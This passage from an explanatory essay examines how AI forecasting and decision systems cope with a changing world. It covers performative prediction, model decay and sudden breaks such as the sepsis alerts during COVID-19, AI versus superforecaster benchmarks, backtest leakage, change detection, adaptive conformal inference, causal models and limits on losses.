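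However, the group of models is also a method for turning past data into a forecast, so the two-worlds proof applies to it. It may recover faster after a jump, but it isn't guaranteed to forecast well on the day of the jump. Kruijssen also finds that the method works best when the models drift at the same rate as the environment. He outlines a way to tune the models' drift rate from experience, which would work only if later jumps resembled earlier ones.

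Designers can't always list the possible changes in advance. Gazi and colleagues describe a program that beat champion human players at a racing game. It needed no further learning because the essentials of the game stayed the same from race to race. They contrast it with phone apps that learn when to send people health advice. Within a few years, new technology can change how users respond to messages and even which measurements are available. A prior over the old measurements gives no probabilities for the new ones, so people have to redesign the system.

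### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sometimes using a forecast causes the change. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a government can't simply use patterns in past economic data to choose a new policy, because people's behaviour depended on the old policy (the *Lucas critique*). Suppose unemployment has tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might try to create jobs by raising inflation, but once firms and workers expected higher prices, they would adjust wages, and the extra jobs might not appear.

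Machine learning researchers study a related problem under the name *performative prediction*, which means prediction whose publication or use changes the distribution of what is predicted. Suppose a town publishes a weekly forecast of how many hundred people will visit its market, and the number who come is

10 + b × forecast.

If b is positive, people like a busy market, so a higher forecast attracts more of them. Each week the town retrains its program on the previous week's attendance, so the new forecast equals that number.

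With b = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0, attendance is 10 hundred, then 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 produces an attendance of 20, so retraining no longer changes the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such a forecast *performatively stable*. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that stable predictions are, roughly speaking, calibrated to the outcomes they produce rather than to past data.

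With b = 1.2, attendance is 10, then 22, 36.4, 53.7, and it keeps growing without limit. The only forecast that would come true is −50, which is impossible because attendance can't be negative. In reality the growth would stop when the town ran out of visitors, but the formula fitted to the early weeks doesn't show when that would happen.

Retraining therefore works only if outcomes don't respond too strongly to forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a general condition for convergence that limits how strong this response can be, depending on the shape of the loss function. For squared error in the market example, the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. *Performative Prediction* shows that retraining can fail to converge if the paper's assumptions don't hold.

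Retraining can fail even when a sensible stable forecast exists. Suppose people dislike crowds, and b = −1. With attendance measured in hundreds, a forecast of 0 brings 10 and a forecast of 10 brings 0. If the town retrains on only the latest week, it alternates between these two forecasts forever and never reaches 5, which would be correct. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that using data from earlier rounds of retraining makes convergence possible in a wider range of cases. If this town averages the attendance of the last two weeks, its forecasts run 0, 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25 and eventually settle at 5.

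A stable forecast may also be less accurate than an unstable one. Suppose the average attendance is 10 whatever the town announces, but the variance is 4 when the forecast is 10 and 1 when it is 11. The average squared error is then 4 for a forecast of 10, but only 2 for a forecast of 11 (a variance of 1 plus a squared bias of 1). A program that retrains on the latest data would still go back to 10, because 10 is the best forecast for that data.

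### Forecasts that cannot be correct

Some published forecasts have no correct value. Suppose a flood is certain without sandbags and impossible with them, and residents put them out whenever the town announces a flood probability of 50% or more. If the town announces 50% or more, the true probability is 0, and if it announces less, the true probability is 1. Randomising the forecast does not help, because the residents respond after seeing it, which has the same effect as an opponent choosing the weather after seeing each forecast.

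The difficulty comes from the sudden change in behaviour at 50%. If the true probability of a flood instead fell smoothly from 100% to 0% as the announced probability rose from 0% to 100%, the two would be equal at some value, and the town could announce that value and be correct. In the original case, the town could correctly forecast a 100% chance of a flood if it kept the forecast secret, but it would then flood.

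### When actions affect later costs

Ordinary regret treats the sequence of events as fixed, so it can be badly misleading when the town's own actions affect that sequence. Suppose a neighbouring town opens a sluice whenever the barrier was up the night before. The river then rises, and a lowered barrier costs 5 in flood damage, while a raised one costs 1. If the barrier was down the night before, the sluice stays shut and there is no flood.

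Suppose the river is high on the first night, and the town puts up its barrier on each of 10,000 nights, at a total cost of 10,000. With the same sequence of high water, never using the barrier would have cost 50,000, so the town appears to have saved 40,000. But if the town had left the barrier down, it would have been flooded once, at a cost of 5, and the neighbours would have kept the sluice shut from then on. *Policy regret* is the town's cost minus what the other policy would actually have cost, so here it is 9,995.

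Nobody can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Suppose there are two possible worlds in which the first night's action determines all later costs. In one, starting with the barrier up leads to a cost of 1 every night, and starting with it down leads to no further cost. In the other, the reverse is true. The town has no data on the first night, so in at least one of these worlds it has at least a 50% chance of making the wrong choice, which it can never undo.

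In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari showed that low policy regret is possible if the environment responds only to a fixed number of recent actions. A learner can then repeat each action long enough for the effects of earlier ones to wear off before judging it. In the sluice example, the effect lasts one night, so if the town left the barrier down for a week, it would have at most one flood and would see that the remaining nights were free of flooding. But the town would have to know that its neighbours responded only to the night before, and it could not learn from a week's trial whether they also responded to earlier nights.

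## How systems trained on the past have done on later events

The proofs about changing environments show that a learner can fail, but not how often real ones do. To measure this, researchers train a system on data up to some date and test it on later data. The more common test sets aside a random share of the data, so the training and test cases come from the same years. *Drift Happens* (2026) points out that a system can do well on such a test and still fail on future data.

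### Gradual decay

In *Wild-Time* (2022), Yao, Choi and colleagues built six prediction tasks from five datasets of dated records. For each task, they trained a model on records from earlier years, such as hospital admissions up to 2013, and compared its score on new cases from those years with its score on cases from later years.

| Task | Score on the training years | Score on later years |
|---|---|---|
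| Student's gender, from a yearbook photo | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days, from medical codes | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital, from medical codes | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category, from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Subject of a scientific preprint, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is how often, as a percentage, the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 50 on that measure. The drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores (the paper's abstract gives 20%).

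These numbers don't show how common decay is, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which performance fell substantially. Accuracy also doesn't always fall steadily with time. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on students from the early 1990s than on students from the early 1980s, perhaps because some hairstyles had come back. The later scores are also still far better than guessing. A model that has to choose among 172 possible subjects for a preprint still gets 46% right years later, so some of what it learned still applies.

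Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested whether models get worse with age even when the data doesn't change abruptly. They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 airports, waiting times at four hospital clinics, the prices of 11 shares, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they ran a linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network. For each of the 128 pairs of method and dataset, they ran 20,000 simulations, each time training the model on one year of data and testing it on data from a randomly chosen number of days later. Performance degraded with age in 91% of the pairs.

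Some models got worse slowly, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a good first year, but the linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Both had the same data, so the difference must have come from the methods' inductive assumptions and settings. The assumption at fault is sometimes easy to guess. For example, a random forest, one of the tree methods, averages outcomes from its training data, so unlike a linear regression, it can never forecast a share price above the highest in that data.

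The 91% figure counts slow and explosive decay alike, so it doesn't measure how large the losses were. It also rests on fewer than 128 independent cases, because 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or shares, and delays at different airports tend to rise and fall together.

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, also do worse on later text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models trained on text from different years. Some years are harder to predict than others, so the paper subtracts the loss (prediction error) of a model trained on the test year itself from each model's loss. The difference grows with the number of years between training and test, and it grows faster when the test year is later than the training year than when it is earlier. One likely reason is that people write about the past, so training text covers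 earlier years but contains nothing about what happened in later ones.

### How much retraining recovers

In Vela and colleagues' simulations, models launched on random dates typically had about the same error just after launch as at training. Frequent retraining would therefore probably keep most of these models near their original accuracy, at least while the data stay as steady as the data the researchers chose.

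In *Temporal Generalization* (2025), a model trained on older data had 30% higher perplexity on news summaries from later months than a model adapted with more recent data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, and a 30% increase adds about 0.38 bits of logarithmic loss per word or word fragment. The comparison shows how much the recent data helped, but not whether the adapted model did as well as the old one had on summaries from its own period.

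Favouring recent data can also make predictions worse. Yao and colleagues tried four methods that update a model period by period, giving the most influence to the last periods before the test. These methods raised accuracy from 46% to about 50% on preprints, and the best of them raised it from 61% to 66% on hospital readmissions. But they lowered accuracy from 54% to 44% on satellite images, and the score for predicting deaths in hospital fell from 73 to about 62. None of the 13 methods in the study consistently beat ordinary training. The 20-day window used for the town involved the same trade-off between having recent data and having plenty of it.

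Retraining also requires someone to keep recording outcomes. Vela and colleagues note that hospitals and other high-risk users have mostly avoided automatic retraining.

### Sudden breaks

Both of these studies left out sudden changes on purpose. The COVID-19 pandemic supplied one that nobody could leave out.

In early 2020 many American hospitals used a program from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before the hospitals began cancelling routine operations with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University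 of Michigan's hospital switched its program off in April 2020.

The number of alerts does not measure their accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the remaining patients were sicker on average once the hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But nurses who had learned to take alerts seriously when one patient in eleven had one were now getting them for one in five, and many of those patients had a disease that did not exist when Epic built the program.

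Google Flu Trends, an older and better understood case, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. Yao and colleagues write that it worked remarkably well in 2008 but was predicting twice the true incidence by 2013. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

"The Parable of Google Flu" attributes the errors of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches, to two causes. First, Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched only 1,152 data points on flu. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance, and others will match because people search for them more in winter, not because of flu. The program therefore missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu, which came outside the usual season. Second,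 the engineers had assumed that the relationship between searches and flu would stay the same from year to year, but Google kept changing its search engine. For example, it began suggesting related searches, which probably led healthy people to search for flu more often.

Lazer and colleagues also found that extrapolating from the government's flu reports, even three-week-old ones, would have been more accurate.

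### Patterns that fade once people use them

A pattern in share prices can disappear because traders discover it. If shares of a certain kind reliably rise in January, traders will buy them in December, which pushes the price up early and removes the profit. This is an example of performative prediction. A published pattern may also fail to appear in later data because the original finding was a coincidence. Researchers who test a hundred meaningless patterns should expect about five to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

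R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They collected 97 company characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns, and measured the profit from trading on each one in three periods: the years covered by the original paper's data, the years from then until publication, and the years after publication.

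Between the end of the original data and publication, few traders had heard of the patterns, so any fall in profit should mostly reflect patterns that were accidents of that data. Profits in this period were 26% lower than in the original data. After publication they were 58% lower, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 percentage points to traders acting on the research. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original study would on average have earned 7.4% in the period before publication and 4.2% afterwards.

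Accident could explain at most the 26% drop in the middle period, because academics circulate drafts and give talks before they publish, so some traders would already have acted. Profits held up better for shares that are risky or expensive to trade, as one would expect if traders caused the rest of the decline. The study also suggests that the 97 patterns were not all flukes. If they had been, the average profit should have dropped to about zero as soon as the original data ended, but about three quarters of it survived.

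### Asking language models about the future

Large language models can answer questions on almost any subject, and their training data stop at some date, so people can test them on later events. *ForecastBench* is an ongoing test that uses only questions still open when the forecasts come in. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, reported that the best models at the time did worse than the superforecasters.

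The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The Institute, which runs the test, extended the trend in a straight line and predicted that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

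The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues that the models caught up in July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The straight-line extrapolation, a simple form of induction, had therefore given roughly the right date.

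Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the superforecasters never saw the questions that the 2026 systems answered. The Institute has to estimate how they would have done, and it agrees that this estimate grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the dispute, but its criticism of the comparison's design is correct.

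Another objection concerns the half of the test that comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where forecasters receive the current market price along with each question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic who published his code, checked whether anyone had improved on that price. By 11 August, 527 forecasters had taken the test, and 442 of them, nearly all of those with enough resolved market questions, had done worse than the price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, once he allowed for the number of forecasters. The superforecasters did not clearly beat the price either, so the result is more a reason to doubt how well the market questions measure anyone's skill than evidence that people are better.

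Some companies say their systems do beat the market. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at the company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million, a gain of about 55,000-fold, in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Someone betting at fair odds has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that, but if a million people tried, up to 18 could succeed by luck. It may well have been skill, but his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and a list of the biggest winners is poor evidence of skill because it can include people who were just lucky.

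### Humans and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids the problem of old human scores. Its professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same open questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The score depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

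*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's scores against the professionals over six seasons. The bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the second half of 2024, −17.7 and −20.0 in the first half of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer score means that the bots gave the true outcome about 0.3% less probability than the professionals did. This does not show that the teams are equal, because the reported p-value (0.935) implies that the data are consistent with anything from a deficit of about 6.5 points to a lead of about 6. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the good results apply to the best systems, not to AI forecasters in general.

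On 5 September 2026 an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best human forecasters. For a similar reason, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, but it concludes that AI forecasters are now hard for skilled people to beat.

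These results have different weaknesses. The Institute's human scores are old, a problem Metaculus doesn't have. Market prices included in the questions can't explain the bots' progress at Metaculus, because the professionals could look up the same prices. It is reasonable to believe that the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months.

### Which questions they do well on

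AI systems first matched superforecasters on questions that ForecastBench generates from published statistics, such as share prices, economic data and counts of armed conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models may have an advantage on these questions because it helps to look up a lot of data and work out how often something has happened before. Speed helps with other questions too. Telling the Future describes a bot that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The essay also says that bots are sometimes overconfident, misapply the rules of probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

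Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. It also reports that nobody yet has a good measure of how current models do on conditional questions. Decisions depend on such forecasts. A town choosing whether to build a barrier needs to know what will happen if it builds one and what will happen if it doesn't, but only one of those forecasts can ever be checked against what happens.

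Long-range forecasts remain mostly untested. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* observes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus Cup covers four months. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a commercial system puts the chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040 at 7%. Its reasons are sensible, but nobody can check the forecast for years, and one outcome would reveal little about whether 7% was right. Some short-range questions are easy to check but of little use, such as those about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings mentioned in *AIA Forecaster* (2025).

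Surprising events hardly appear in tournament questions, and this is difficult to fix because somebody has to think of an event before they can write a question about it. The summer Cup included a question on whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. The surprise was presumably the outbreak itself, which had begun before anyone wrote the question. A forecaster could therefore score excellently in every tournament and still be no better than anyone else at foreseeing the most damaging events.

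### Leaks from the future

Waiting for events is slow, so developers also test their systems on questions whose answers are already known, which is called backtesting. The system is supposed to use only information available before the outcome was known, but later information easily gets in. The model's training data may include reports of the event, or a search engine may return a page with an old date whose text someone updated later. Telling the model to ignore what it learned about the event doesn't solve the problem, because it can't reliably separate memorized facts from inferences.

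A small leak can change a ranking. Suppose a system would score 0.10 on a hundred open questions, where superforecasters score 0.081. If its searches find the answers to 20 otherwise typical questions, its score on those drops to about zero and its average to 0.08. It then seems slightly better than the superforecasters, although its ability to forecast hasn't changed.

Backtests can mislead even when no later information leaks into them. Developers can rerun the same old questions as often as they like, changing the instructions each time and keeping the changes that improve the results. Some of those changes will fit the old questions by chance, as some share-price patterns fit the years in which researchers found them.

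### Past futures and future futures

A fairly run live forecasting tournament may look like an answer to Hume's problem of induction. The forecasters made their predictions before the events happened, and the predictions were good. So people do have evidence about how well induction predicts the future.

Every question Metaculus has scored is now in the past, so Hume's objection applies to its record as it does to any other. Russell called times that were once future but have now passed "past futures", and distinguished them from the "future futures" people want to know about. In a version of Goodman's puzzle, two forecasters have made the same forecasts so far, but one will reverse its forecasts from tomorrow. Both would rank equally on every leaderboard today.

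Google Flu Trends shows that this problem also arises in practice. Its record in 2008 was excellent and genuine, but it reflected how people searched under the conditions of those years, and nothing in it showed how long those conditions would last. To find that out, someone would have had to study search engines and human behaviour, and rely on other inductions about them.

A sceptic about induction cannot use the failures as evidence that systems will fail in future either. Someone who argues that hospital programs will break down in the next pandemic because one did in the last is reasoning from past cases to future ones. Someone who expects a new model to decay because 91% of Vela and colleagues' model-dataset pairs did is doing the same. A person who gave up induction would have no more reason to expect a system to fail tomorrow than to expect it to work.

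## What follows for the design of AI decision systems

Designers of decision systems can't avoid induction, but they can choose which assumptions a system depends on and how much damage a failed assumption does.

### Watching for change

Because some models fail abruptly, retraining on a fixed schedule may come too late. The standard alarm for abrupt failures is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose a town leaves its flood barrier down because the daily chance of rain has been 0.1 for years. The town wants to know if that chance jumps to 0.9, so it keeps a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 after a wet day, falls by 1 after a dry one and never goes below 0. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 4. While the chance of rain stays at 0.1, a false alarm comes about once in 25 years on average. After a jump to 0.9, the alarm takes about five days to sound.

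In general, the town adds the logarithm of a ratio to the score each day. The ratio is the probability of that day's weather after the change divided by its probability before the change. The two logarithms in this example are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the town can count them as 1 and −1.

If the alarm sounded at 3, the average delay would fall to 3.6 days, but false alarms would come about once every three years. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the same trade-off with a series of measurements whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 measurements late. A threshold of 1 would be faster, but it produces a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

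There is a limit to how fast any alarm can be. If false alarms are rare and come every A days on average, the average delay in the worst case can't be much less than

ln A / D,

where D is the average of the logarithms above on a day after the change. For a jump in the chance of rain from 0.1 to 0.9, D is about 1.76, and with A at 25 years the formula gives about five days. For a rise from 0.1 to 0.3, D is only 0.15 and the formula gives 59 days. That rise is still enough to make the barrier worth putting up. The town's alarm would take about 115 days to detect it, because the score assumes a jump to 0.9. As *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) notes, CUSUM is exactly optimal by one worst-case measure of delay, but only if its designers know the distributions before and after the change.

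Designers rarely know what a change will look like or when it will come. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, therefore treat monitoring as gambling. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair or worse if nothing had. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so an alarm set to sound at $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, apart from a small allowance for unrepresentative reference data. But a gambler who bets for years before the change will have lost money. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the dollar among many gamblers who start on different dates, so that one of them starts just after the change with a full share. In tests on artificial data and corrupted photographs, when a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, their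 monitor detected it two to five times faster than earlier monitors did.

They also prove that with this strict limit on false alarms, the delay in detecting a change has to grow with the logarithm of the time before it, even if the monitor's designers know the distributions before and after the change.

Correct answers often arrive late or never, so the monitor checks a model's inputs rather than its mistakes. It would miss the faulty barometer from the section on changing environments, because the fault left the mix of readings unchanged. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests for a rise in the model's average loss instead. This test would catch the faulty barometer, but it requires some information about outcomes.

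The two-worlds proof applies to alarms too, so no alarm can respond to a change before the change affects the data. If the town's score was at 0 when the weather changed, the town floods at least four times before the alarm sounds. The alarm shows that the old forecasts no longer apply, but not what should replace them, so the designers need to choose a default in advance.

### Prediction sets that adjust after each error

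A system can also state its uncertainty as a range, for example that the river will peak between 1.2 and 1.9 metres, and aim for 90% of its ranges to contain the outcome. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of earlier forecasts were within 35 centimetres of the truth, the range extends 35 centimetres either side of the new forecast. About 90% of such ranges will contain the outcome if past and future cases are exchangeable.

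Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a way to do without exchangeability. Their method keeps a level αₜ, the share of past errors that the next range may be too narrow to cover, and changes it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each success raises the level by 0.001.

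If the level falls below 0, the range includes every possible value and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −0.01 and 1.01. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the gap between the average error rate and the target is the total change in the level divided by γT. For a level that starts at 0.1, the gap is at most

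(0.9 + 0.01)/(0.01 × T),

which is 0.0091 over 10,000 rounds. The error rate is then between 9.09% and 10.91%, whatever sequence of events occurs.

Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict the volatility of share prices. For four shares on which ordinary conformal prediction clearly failed, their ranges contained the true value close to 90% of the time over every two-year period, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 American counties in the 2020 election, working from east to west. The ordinary method's coverage dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%.

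The guarantee is much weaker over shorter periods. After a year of daily forecasts, the bound is 25 percentage points, which allows an error rate of 35%. Late feedback weakens the guarantee further. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that when forecasts are made ten days ahead, the method splits into ten interleaved copies, each updating every tenth day. The bound over 10,000 rounds is then about ten times as large, or 9 percentage points.

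The guarantee also depends on the range being able to include every possible outcome. *SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in time series, states a similar bound for a version that keeps the level between 0.001 and 0.999, but that bound can't be derived by adding up the updates once the level reaches a limit. If the widest permitted range is finite and every outcome falls outside it, the level stays at 0.001 and the error rate is 100%.

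Even a system that meets the target can be useless. If it answers "any height" on nine days out of every ten and gives an empty range on the tenth, it is wrong exactly 10% of the time. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that, in general, a correct long-run error rate does not ensure informative ranges or reliable coverage at any particular time.

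The errors may also come when they do the most harm. Suppose the river floods every tenth night, and the ranges cover its height on ordinary nights but never on flood nights. Nine successes raise the level by 0.009 and the miss lowers it by 0.009, so the method never makes a lasting correction and meets its target exactly while missing every flood. The usual update also ignores the size of a miss, as *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) points out, so a flood two metres above the range counts the same as one a centimetre above it. Under a stricter condition given by Höltgen, probability forecasts correctly predict a decision-maker's total utility if they are calibrated separately on each set of events with the same utility. The calibration is separate because the number of errors determines the total loss only when every error causes the same loss.

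Holding the error rate close to the target makes the ranges worse even when nothing is changing. Over 10 million rounds, a perfect forecaster whose ranges each have a 10% chance of missing will typically be about 950 misses above or below the expected million, just by luck. With the settings above, the adaptive method can never be more than 91 misses off, so it has to compensate for luck by making some ranges too wide and others too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this is unavoidable to some degree for any method that must keep its error rate closer to the target than luck would. A method that may drift from the target by about as much as luck would produce can do roughly as well on i.i.d. data as ordinary conformal prediction. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a strict quota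 of misses makes the ranges larger even for a forecaster who already knows the best rule.

### Causal models

People who know why a forecast works can sometimes correct it before collecting new data. If the town learns that its new barometer shows falls as rises, it can reverse the readings. To do this it needs a *causal model*, which describes what affects what. Falling pressure moves the needle and brings rain, but moving the needle by hand would not bring rain. A table of how often rain followed each reading does not contain this information.

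Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to cope with a wide enough range of changes. Their agent sees some of the relevant variables, learns exactly which change has occurred, and makes a choice that doesn't affect the environment. The possible changes include fixing a variable at some value, reversing it, and random mixtures of these. If the agent chooses optimally after every change, then in almost all decision problems its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. If it only has low regret, meaning that its choices are nearly as good as the best possible ones, they determine an approximate model whose errors shrink as regret falls. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

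The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose there is a probability q that engineers will open a sluice, which would certainly flood the town. Otherwise they will leave the river alone, and the chance of a natural flood is p. The agent puts up the barrier when the total chance of a flood exceeds 0.2. If it starts doing so when q reaches 1/9, then 1/9 + (8/9)p = 0.2, so it must be acting as if p were 0.1. Similar experiments on other variables show how they affect one another.

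*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this approach to agents that pursue goals over several steps. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of such goals must have learned how its actions change the state of the world. An agent that looks only one step ahead may do well without learning this.

These theorems describe what a successful agent must know, but not how to build one. Data on two variables are often equally consistent with either one causing the other, and Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Their theorem also doesn't cover some changes, such as those that introduce new variables. The agent in their theorem knows exactly what has changed, which puts it in a much better position than a town facing an unexpected change.

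A causal model of the past also doesn't by itself show how long its relations will last. To use one after a change, people have to assume that the parts nobody has interfered with still work as before, for example that falling pressure still brings rain. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed distribution, and it often has better support, because scientists have tested many physical mechanisms under varied conditions. But a midnight version of any causal model, like the midnight hypothesis about energy in the section on Hume, would fit every past experiment just as well. Where the mechanism consists of people's habits, the relations do change, as they did for Google Flu Trends.

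*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) argues that good explanations can extrapolate to new conditions where inductive models can't. One example is general relativity, which predicted black holes before anyone had observed one. This is a good reason to look for explanations, but anyone who uses relativity to predict the future still assumes that it will continue to hold.

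### Choosing by the worst case

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for cases where nobody can settle on a single probability. Under their *maxmin* rule, the decision-maker starts with a set of priors, works out the lowest expected utility each act has under any of them, and chooses the act for which this lowest value is highest.

After 90 wet days in 100, the rain forecaster and the desert program from the first section gave tomorrow's rain probabilities of 0.89 and 0.08. A town that can't decide between them can compare the worst case for each action. Leaving the barrier down has an expected loss of up to 5 × 0.89, or about 4.5, while putting it up costs 1, so the town puts it up. If one of the two probabilities is correct, the town's expected loss is never higher than the worst case it planned for.

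Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, but the axioms don't determine which priors belong in the set. If the town includes every coherent prior, it will never learn anything from the weather. Some prior in the set will make rain tomorrow almost certain after any record that is possible under at least one of them, so the town will raise the barrier every night. If the true chance of rain is 0.1, the town loses 0.5 a night more than it would by leaving the barrier down, or about 180 a year. A smaller set would reduce this loss but might exclude the truth, as a single prior might.

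Caution can also prevent learning. In the earlier example of the old and new pumps, one prior that predicts ruined drains is enough to stop the town from ever trying the new pump, even if every other prior in the set favours it. And if every act could end in disaster, the rule gives little guidance, because all the worst cases are about equally bad.

Minimising the largest regret is a less cautious alternative to maxmin. With two possible worlds, one wet and one dry, the town put up its barrier with probability 0.8 under the regret rule, but would always put it up under maxmin.

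### Limiting what a mistake can cost

Suppose a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure. If each trial had an independent probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 0.003. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.3%, or roughly three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day would fail about three times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, its owners would need about three million trials without a failure.

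This calculation assumes that the trials are i.i.d. and that later use resembles them. Suppose all 1,000 trials took place on ten days, and whether the system fails depends only on the conditions that day. The record then amounts to ten trials, and the same calculation allows a failure rate as high as 26%. If the conditions that cause failure have never occurred, as with the sepsis program before COVID-19, no number of trials under the old conditions will reveal the failures.

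Owners can limit the damage without estimating a failure rate. If no single decision can lose more than 5, and they stop the system as soon as its total losses reach 100, it will lose less than 105. This guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of events, but the limit on each decision must hold, losses must be visible before the next decision, and the system must actually stop. If a thousand copies of a program act at once, they could lose 5,000 before anyone sees the total. The cap on total losses can also shut down a useful system after a run of bad luck.

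When a step can be reversed, people can learn from mistakes with less harm. The town could test its new pump on one isolated stretch of drain. Gazi and colleagues describe a similar cycle for programs that learn from their users. The program learns during use, then analysts study the data and revise the program before releasing the next version. They warn that experiments on people have to stay within limits, partly because someone who gets badly timed health messages may delete the app, which ends the experiment. People also have to predict whether a step is reversible. If a town switches off its forecasting program after ten years, it may find that nobody remembers how to forecast without it.

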